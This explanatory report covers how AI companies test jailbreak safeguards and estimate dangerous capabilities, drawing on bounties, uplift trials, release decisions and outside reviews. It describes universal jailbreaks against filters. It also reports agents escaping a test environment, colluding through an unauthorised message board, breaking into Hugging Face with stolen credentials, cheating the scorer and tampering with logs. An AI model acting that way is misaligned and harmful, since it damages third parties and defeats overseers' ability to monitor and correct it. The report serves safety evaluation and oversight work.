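The average evasion time is 0.2 days per answer, the same as when Larch passed in the first worked example. But if a third of the novices resemble each red-teamer, 12% persist on average. With the same ten attempts a year and 10% chance of success, there are 0.12 successful attacks a year. Subtracting the 0.02 that would happen without Larch leaves 0.10, well over the limit of 0.04. Most of this comes from novices who resemble the first red-teamer.

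Real novices are probably less skilled than the red team, so the true figure may be lower. A red-team exercise does not measure how much lower, so estimating the difference requires a judgement about the novices.

A test can understate the value of the developer's daily filter updates. A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak in the morning could collect all 100 answers before the update, while a novice in a laboratory could use only about ten that day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update the filters during the test either every 24 hours or as soon as a red-teamer has as many answers as a novice could use in a day. This assumes that novices gain little by collecting answers early, which is reasonable for questions about experiments that haven't failed yet but less so for a complete set of instructions.

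Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also acknowledge that it is hard to apply when an attacker could cause great harm with only a few answers, or when there are so many routes to harm that no list of requests can represent them. For the second problem, they suggest testing the harmful requests that most resemble legitimate ones, because a red team that can't get answers to those probably can't get answers to the rest.

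Sharma and colleagues also tried to connect their bounty results to real harm with a simpler calculation. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a long process. In the harshest case for an attacker, where one missing answer ends the attempt, the attacker would complete a 20-step process only 0.004% of the time.

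That calculation treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the bounty, participants answered the easiest question in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. The filters would give much less protection than the calculation suggests against an attacker who needed help with only the easy steps and could look up the rest.

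### What the bounty programmes found

For the 2025 bounty, Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 actively participated. It gave them ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, although nine contained answers to more than six.

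Active participants in the first bounty spent about 26 hours each on average. The four universal jailbreaks in the later version took an average of 27 hours, so many people in the first bounty may have stopped before they had a realistic chance of finding one. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, which is low for a skilled security researcher. Sharma and colleagues accept that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

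Some of the participants' partial successes were less dangerous than they looked. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to include the right terms.

Cunningham and colleagues used similar bounties to compare four later versions of the filters, this time with eight target questions. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

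| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final version refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, so it was practical to use, unlike the 2025 prototype. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but the numbers are too small to show that it was the strongest. If its true rate matched that of the two versions above it in the table, a test of this size would find at most one high-risk jailbreak nearly half the time. Even with the oldest version's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed some of the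 questions and payments between tests, and the filters protected different AI models, though Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model made little difference.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the person who found the high-risk jailbreak needed 30 hours. The total gives some idea of how rare such a success is when people work alone. Once people share jailbreaks, the 30 hours matter more, because many attackers can use what one person found in that time.

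### Repeated tests by a government institute

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of tests, including attacks on the safeguards of leading AI systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but some systems had become much harder to break. It compared two systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

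How much this roughly 40-fold increase matters depends on the threat model. Larch's novice attacker already needs 40 days. If a novice could break the safeguards in seven hours, and the jailbreak kept working, the attack would take about 41 days and nearly as many people would persist as before. But the institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts. If a novice took 100 times as long, or about 88 eight-hour days, the whole attack would take 128 days, fewer than one novice in twenty would persist, and Larch would pass.

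The institute's figures also vary widely by type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this testing, reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer could truthfully quote either figure, so it needs to specify the type of harm in the claim it is testing.

A capability estimate is a poor guide to how strong a model's safeguards are. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to misuse, which it measured using attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

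The time people spend on an attack may become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test that records only people's time could understate what an attacker with computing power can do, so testers should also record the number of attempts and the cost.

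Filters offer little protection when a developer publishes the model itself, because users can switch them off. The developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026, the institute reported a test of this method on publicly available models that work with proteins. Filtering the data removed the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but further training could sometimes restore the removed abilities. To validate this kind of safeguard, testers have to try to recover the capability, which is in effect another capability estimate. Clymer and colleagues distinguish such methods from filters and refusals, which leave the capability in place and restrict access to it.

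### When a company publishes only one result

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews what companies had published about their models before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only the abilities of a version of Claude that rarely refused, and Google only results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards in place.

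The researchers then ran their own tests on four models of that period. To estimate capability, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The questions were harmless enough that the models rarely refused them. To test the safeguards, they rewrote the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Correct answers on the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
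|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o answered over three times as many dangerous requests as o1, but the capability results alone would make the two models look equally dangerous. If someone stole both o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, or found a jailbreak for each, o1 would probably give the attacker more help, though it would look no more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro from the safeguard results alone.

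In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, Bowen and colleagues apply limits of 60% for correct answers and 20% for dangerous requests answered. Under these limits, o1 might be safe to offer through a monitored service, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards. They stress that the limits are arbitrary. If the limit for correct answers were 80%, all four models would count as having acceptably low capabilities.

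The study is better as a demonstration than as a safety assessment. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the unprotected models, so they could not check what the models would do without refusals. Their safeguard test also used a fixed list of 39 requests, so a single request changes the result by more than two percentage points. They treat such results as lower bounds on the possible harm and recommend that companies also report how hard their safeguards are to get around.

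One objection to requiring these tests is that a safety case needs only one good argument. If the unprotected model clearly can't help with a weapon, the developer can release it even if it never refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing its safeguards anyway would help the company prepare for more capable models. That is a good reason to do the test, but a weaker reason to delay a release for it. Making an unrestricted version for testing also creates a security risk, because that version would be more dangerous if stolen.

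### Tests by builders and by others

The Anthropic bounties were only partly independent tests. Outsiders carried out the attacks, but Anthropic built the filters, wrote the rules, chose the questions, paid the participants and graded the answers.

| Test | Who attacked | Who set the rules and graded | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on the 2025 prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | Paid outsiders | Anthropic | None, leaving out the installation mistake |
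| Bounties on four later versions (Cunningham and colleagues) | Paid outsiders | Anthropic | In two versions |
| Attacks on the two-stage filter outside the bounty (Cunningham and colleagues) | Experts with automated tools | Unspecified | Yes |
| Government tests up to late 2025 (AI Security Institute) | The institute's experts | The institute | In every system tested |

The second and third rows are the most directly comparable, because both include tests of the two-stage filter. Participants in the bounty made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, although Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort. A developer who relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated the filter. The experts probably succeeded because they had better skills and tools, so the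 comparison is stronger evidence for using several kinds of attacker than for using people with no ties to the company.

Comparing the government tests with the bounties is harder because they used different measures. When the institute compared two systems over time, it measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. It warns that this rate may be a poor guide to risk, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Anthropic's graders compared the detail in each answer with that of an unprotected model. A system could therefore fail the institute's test and pass Anthropic's even if both tests were carried out correctly.

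The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of attacker. Sharma and colleagues did not count the installation mistake as a universal jailbreak because the filters had correctly identified the harmful answers. That makes sense for evaluating the filters, but a release decision concerns the complete system, which had failed. A grader from outside the team that built it might well have recorded a failure.

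*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends separating the red team from the safeguards' developers, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. The red team could come from inside or outside the company. Reviewing documents would not be an adequate substitute, since the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewers who do no hands-on testing are less able to find new weaknesses than a dedicated red team.

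These experiments support separating the builders of safeguards from the testers, but none compared a red team that had also estimated the model's capabilities with one that had not. They also show how much safeguard testers depend on earlier judgements about the threat. In the 2025 bounty, the choice of questions alone could make the filters look several times stronger or weaker. A separate red team that took its questions from the capability testers would have no way to notice a bad choice, so at least some questions should come from experts who had no part in the capability estimate.

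## What happened in actual release decisions

In real releases, testers have faced deadlines, conflicting results and products that changed during the tests. Companies describe some of this in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. The table shows who did each job in five releases. For the three from 2026, the last column lists the decision-makers named in the company's policy.

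| Release | Who estimated capabilities | Who tested safeguards | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, with outside biosecurity experts | Anthropic staff, outside partners and bounty participants | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI staff, with SecureBio and other outside experts | OpenAI staff and 16 red-teamers | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
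| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic staff; the AI Security Institute ran its own tests | Red-teamers, on one part of the monitoring system | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff and outside red-teamers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI staff; Irregular and SecureBio ran their own tests | OpenAI staff, with Apollo Research testing for deception | Chief executive or a delegate |

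### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of protections against misuse and theft, although it had not established whether the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided to do this after launching an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons. The company wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start learning how to improve them.

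According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the Frontier Red Team tested several versions of the model saved during training, including some without refusals, and reported the best score any of them achieved. Another internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, critiqued the findings. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the level of protection.

In an uplift trial of Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. The result fell below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

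That caution was reasonable because the trial was very imprecise. Anthropic gives each average a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the ratio could have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3. The trial also could not have recorded a ratio of 5, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times that.

Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. But it beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte thought the model substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

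Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) defines the attacker that the safeguards had to stop as someone who needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic provisionally left out people who could quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone, and acknowledged that its protection against them was weaker. Yet the uplift trial had measured how good a plan people could write in two days, so the capability result that worried Anthropic came from a kind of use that its main safeguard analysis left out. Anthropic considered sustained help much more important to a real attacker and may be right, but a reviewer who compared the two assessments could have asked for a test of the shorter route.

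Most of the large-scale human testing covered older filters. In a public challenge, 339 people got past those filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Those four took an average of 50 hours, and none took less than 33. The filters that Anthropic released with Opus 4 were smaller, blocked fewer legitimate requests and at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic warned that these filters might be easier to break. It had tested them with automated attacks, and they blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples. A smaller amount of human red-teaming found a few jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it could fix.

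Another experiment measured capabilities and safeguards on the same scale. Anthropic asked 24 people with no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a jailbreak written by an expert. The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave them an extra day because of technical problems. Those with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. The groups were very small, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might preserve more of the model's ability. But a release review can use this kind of result directly, because it shows how much dangerous help remains after an attacker gets past the safeguards.

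Anthropic also expected to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, and estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. At one day in five, an attacker with a 60-day project would have 12 days of access, and someone who saved questions for those days might lose little by waiting. Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to weaken the model's answers, which would reduce the danger. The estimate still depends on the same uncertain assumption about how attackers would use the model.

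Later evidence did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed the protections. In the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer, access to AI did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the work. However, novices with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells about six days sooner.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months after Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and use a customer's files to complete tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as having High biological and chemical capability, while acknowledging that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

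OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model might look only slightly more capable than the last, but several small improvements could add up to enough to cross it. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never notice the cumulative change.

The test results were mixed. On virology troubleshooting, an unprotected version of the agent did no better than older models. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, and it answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. During SecureBio's work, however, the agent's behavior apparently changed. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches, and scored below o3 on two other sets of questions. An outside evaluator who tests a product before launch can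 measure a temporary fault, and readers could mistake the resulting low score for a lack of ability.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with an unprotected version. The experts thought it would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. It still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

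OpenAI's safeguards covered a risk that its capability threshold left out. Its definition of High capability concerns help for novices, but the experts who worked on the threat model were also worried about help for trained biologists, so OpenAI added safeguards against that before launch.

OpenAI published a score for each layer of protection. The model's training led it to respond safely to 87.9% of the hardest prompts from expert red-teamers. A filter for biological content caught 96% of it in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. A second filter, which judged whether that content was dangerous, caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a difficult test. If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of hard requests would get a dangerous answer. But the three figures come from different sets of requests, and a request that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the filters,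 so the true figure could be several times higher.

The Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating and later found the safeguards sufficient. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for its extensive outside red-teaming. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the system card, objected that outsiders had no real way to check whether OpenAI met its own security standard.

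### What precaution changes

Applying safeguards as a precaution weakens the incentive to underestimate capabilities, as does starting work on them early. Anthropic had already decided to protect its next top model, so its testers could report how close Opus 4 was to the threshold without causing months of unplanned delay. Precaution also allowed OpenAI to release ChatGPT agent without first settling a question that might have required long laboratory studies.

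Under the policy Anthropic followed for Opus 4, it had to apply ASL-3 unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A weak or inconclusive test therefore leads to more protection, whereas it would lead to less under a rule that required proof of danger.

But the incentive to underestimate capabilities reappears at the next threshold. Anthropic still had to decide whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4, its stricter level of safeguards, and it concluded with confidence that the model did not. Taking precautions after an inconclusive result would have been much harder there, because Anthropic had not prepared those protections.

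Applying safeguards as a precaution also cannot establish how strong they should be. Larch's filters were strong enough if a novice needed 400 answers, but not if 100 were enough. A developer that applied them without estimating that number would not know whether they were strong enough.

Safeguards also hinder some legitimate users. When Anthropic retrained its filters to block new jailbreaks, the share of harmless biology questions they blocked in one demanding test rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. In a difficult test of OpenAI's second filter, about a third of the flagged content was not dangerous. Both companies planned exemptions for vetted scientists, but those require identity checks and could give attackers another route to exploit.

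A company that applies safeguards as a precaution may also never determine whether the model has the dangerous capability. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. But a company has little reason to spend months establishing that when it will soon replace the model. OpenAI gave almost word for word the same reasoning for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, and in September 2026 it was still describing its biological rating of GPT-6 Astra as precautionary.

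### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in many of the model's test scores. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company offered it only to selected organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The main safeguard was the choice of customers, so Anthropic did not need to show that its filters could withstand attacks from the general public, but it had to trust its customers and their security.

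The AI Security Institute tested the model separately and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic had restricted the model while an important part of the capability estimate was still uncertain, much as it had with Opus 4.

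Anthropic's evidence on its safeguards for Mythos Preview was narrower than it first indicated. Three days after publishing *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the risk that the model might act against its developers' wishes, Anthropic corrected a passage about red-teaming. Testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released a model with slightly greater hacking ability. It offered the same underlying model as two products (The Hacker News, 2026). Claude Fable 5, the public version, has filters that pass flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has no such cyber safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to vetted organisations.

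Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, according to Anthropic's system card, so the capability estimate could not have justified this wider release. Anthropic's stated case for Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on the new filters. The release may also have added less risk than it would have earlier, because defenders had had two months to use Mythos Preview to fix their software and other companies' models had improved.

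Because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, the safeguard argument depends on two claims that different people could check. The first is that the filters catch nearly all dangerous requests, including disguised ones. The second is that Opus 4.8's answers to those requests are safe enough, which is a capability estimate for a model already in use.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests because the filters detect the tests. This shows that the filters recognise ordinary test questions, but not how long a skilled attacker would need to get around them, so the internal and external red-teaming is more relevant to the release decision.

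Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on the models' hacking ability in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had not caused a catastrophe. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, Epoch found that the improvement in exploiting software flaws was real and large, about seven months ahead of the trend and well beyond GPT-5.5. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Reports of newly discovered flaws rose sharply during Project Glasswing, but so did spending on the search, and Epoch could not separate the effect of the spending from that of the model.

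This review supported part of Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview. It was little help in the decision to release Fable 5, because that decision depended on how well the filters worked. It also shows that an outside check on capabilities may help catch overestimates, since a company can gain publicity by describing its model as dangerously powerful.

The filters made the system less useful to users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch to Opus 4.8. He also noted that users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

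The same review describes a safeguard that Anthropic withdrew within 48 hours of a hostile reaction. In a narrow set of cases, the company had planned to alter requests without telling the user, so that Fable 5 would not help others develop frontier models. Such hidden changes could also lead outside evaluators to mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best effort. Anthropic switched to visibly passing these requests to Opus 4.8.

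Anthropic later raised its estimate of a different risk, that of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' wishes, from "very low" to "low". The change appeared in the system card for the updated models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which cited newly disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during hacking tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out a Critical capability level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It rated the model Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI had 27 days between this announcement and the release to put in place the safeguards its framework requires for a Critical model, although it had begun some of the protective work earlier.

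Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists safeguards OpenAI announced, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of its tool use. Encryption makes theft harder, while isolation and monitoring limit what the model can do without permission. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI tried to prevent misuse by customers by restricting Astra at launch to defensive work, such as checking code for weaknesses, and blocking requests to create exploits. OpenAI planned to offer more advanced work first to a group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

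Each kind of protection needs its own evidence. The section on capability experiments describes the system card's results on unwanted behaviour and deliberate underperformance. Those results do not show how long a criminal would need to get a working exploit from the version released to customers.

OpenAI kept changing the card after release. On 22 September it reported updating some tests of the model's behaviour and added Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added a section on Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. A safeguard that works for a chatbot may be inadequate for an agent that acts without waiting for a request, so OpenAI needed to check whether its earlier validation still applied, even though the model was the same.

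The UK test on a simulated company network supported the Critical rating of both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test provides no evidence about how well those safeguards work. It does give a reason to re-examine the newer model's safeguards, because, judging by the costs in the test, an attacker who had jailbroken both models could make two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra for the same money.

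### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an OpenAI capability test in July 2026, the company's agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws. The models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. They used stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its test.

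Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate environments, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt's summary reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

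The Decoder had described the agents' actions as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Their investigation covered 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen.

Agents that trick the scoring system can get credit for attacks they never carried out, which makes the capability estimate too high. But in this incident the agents also successfully attacked a real company with real defenders, which is stronger evidence of hacking ability than success on most simulated networks. Testers who looked only at the scores could have missed both the cheating and the real attack.

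It also shows that a capability test needs safeguards of its own. Without the refusals and filters that protect the public, testers have to rely on the barriers around the test, monitoring, and people who can stop it. Someone should attack those barriers before the test begins.

How strong the barriers must be depends on the capability the test is supposed to measure. Developers can therefore assume a new model is considerably better than the last one. They can start with a few agents and no internet connection, then relax the limits in stages while someone checks that the barriers hold.

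Capability testers are badly placed to supervise containment alone. Internet access and large numbers of cooperating agents can raise a model's score, but they also make the model harder to contain. A separate containment team with the authority to stop a test would have no stake in a high score. This is a stronger argument for dividing the work than any of the releases provides, but it concerns safety during the test, not the validation of safeguards for customers.

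Several US states have alleged that OpenAI was negligent. In a letter on behalf of a group of states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) alleged that an agent escaped by exploiting a software vulnerability, which is broadly consistent with other accounts. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further in August, when he issued a subpoena and alleged that OpenAI had run the model without reasonable controls or oversight. Reuters had reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

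California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). That claim involves both the capability estimate and the validation of safeguards. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack depends on what it knew, or could have known, about its models' abilities in July, a month before it warned that Astra might be Critical, and whether the safeguards were adequate depends on how well they should have contained a model with those abilities.

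California had already required some oversight when it cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The company agreed to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites reporting by POLITICO. A committee that meets to consider a release may act too late to prevent an accident during testing.

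### Decisions the public does not see

Companies seldom announce that a model failed its review, or that a second team found a mistake in time to fix it. Mythos Preview is unusual because Anthropic publicised its decision to hold the model back. The public learned about OpenAI's failed containment only after the agents had attacked another company, which had its own reasons to investigate. If separate assessments often prevented bad releases, the public would not hear about most of those cases, or about most cases in which a single team caught the problem just as well.

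The lack of a known catastrophe after a release is also weak evidence that the review was right. In the first Larch example, the developer estimated that the release would add 0.03 successful attacks a year, but the true figure might have been 0.48. The chance of a year with no added attacks is 97% at the lower rate and 62% at the higher one, so such a year would favour the developer's estimate by only about 1.6 to 1.

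Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models private, and OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report for ChatGPT agent, both partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether the capability testers and the red team assumed the same attacker. The mismatch in the Opus 4 documents is visible only because Anthropic published an unusual amount about both assessments.

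## Reviews by outside evaluators and their independence

Outside evaluators who see a company's private documents can check claims that the public has to take on trust. METR has done this for Anthropic since October 2025. Anthropic set terms that heavily affected what METR could find and publish.

### METR's disputes with Anthropic's reports

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed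 more analysis. Anthropic sent a revised text in March, and METR (2026) published a review of each version and described the differences.

METR (2026) had more serious objections to Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR accepted the conclusion but not the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

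Sample size matters a lot when a company wants to show that a capability is absent. Suppose Larch's developer asked 20 randomly chosen employees whether Larch could replace a researcher, and all 20 said no. As many as 14% of its staff might still think it could.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. METR gave Anthropic's planned revision of the report the same verdict in its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's review appeared in May, too late to affect the original decision.

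Preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

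The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR had reviewed two reports on that model without knowing about the incident, because Anthropic didn't know about it either. Reviewers who depend on a company's records will miss whatever the company has overlooked, unless they search the records themselves. Outsiders can also introduce errors. All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, in which a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet.

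### A threshold at a factor of two

METR's closest dispute with Anthropic concerned the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic's models can reach by doubling the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's public report in August 2026 said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

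METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An independent check should be most valuable in a case this close to the threshold. The case also illustrates a problem with Anthropic's policy. The company's finding that the threshold had not been reached removed one of the two grounds for requiring outside review, and an outside reviewer then questioned that finding.

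METR could not settle how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Most of its team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's main calculation gave 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Extra access let METR tell readers that the public wording sounded more certain than Anthropic's private estimate, but it did not make the speedup much easier to measure.

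### A safety case reviewed from public documents

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review with far less access. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company clarified its main claim before they started and commented on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

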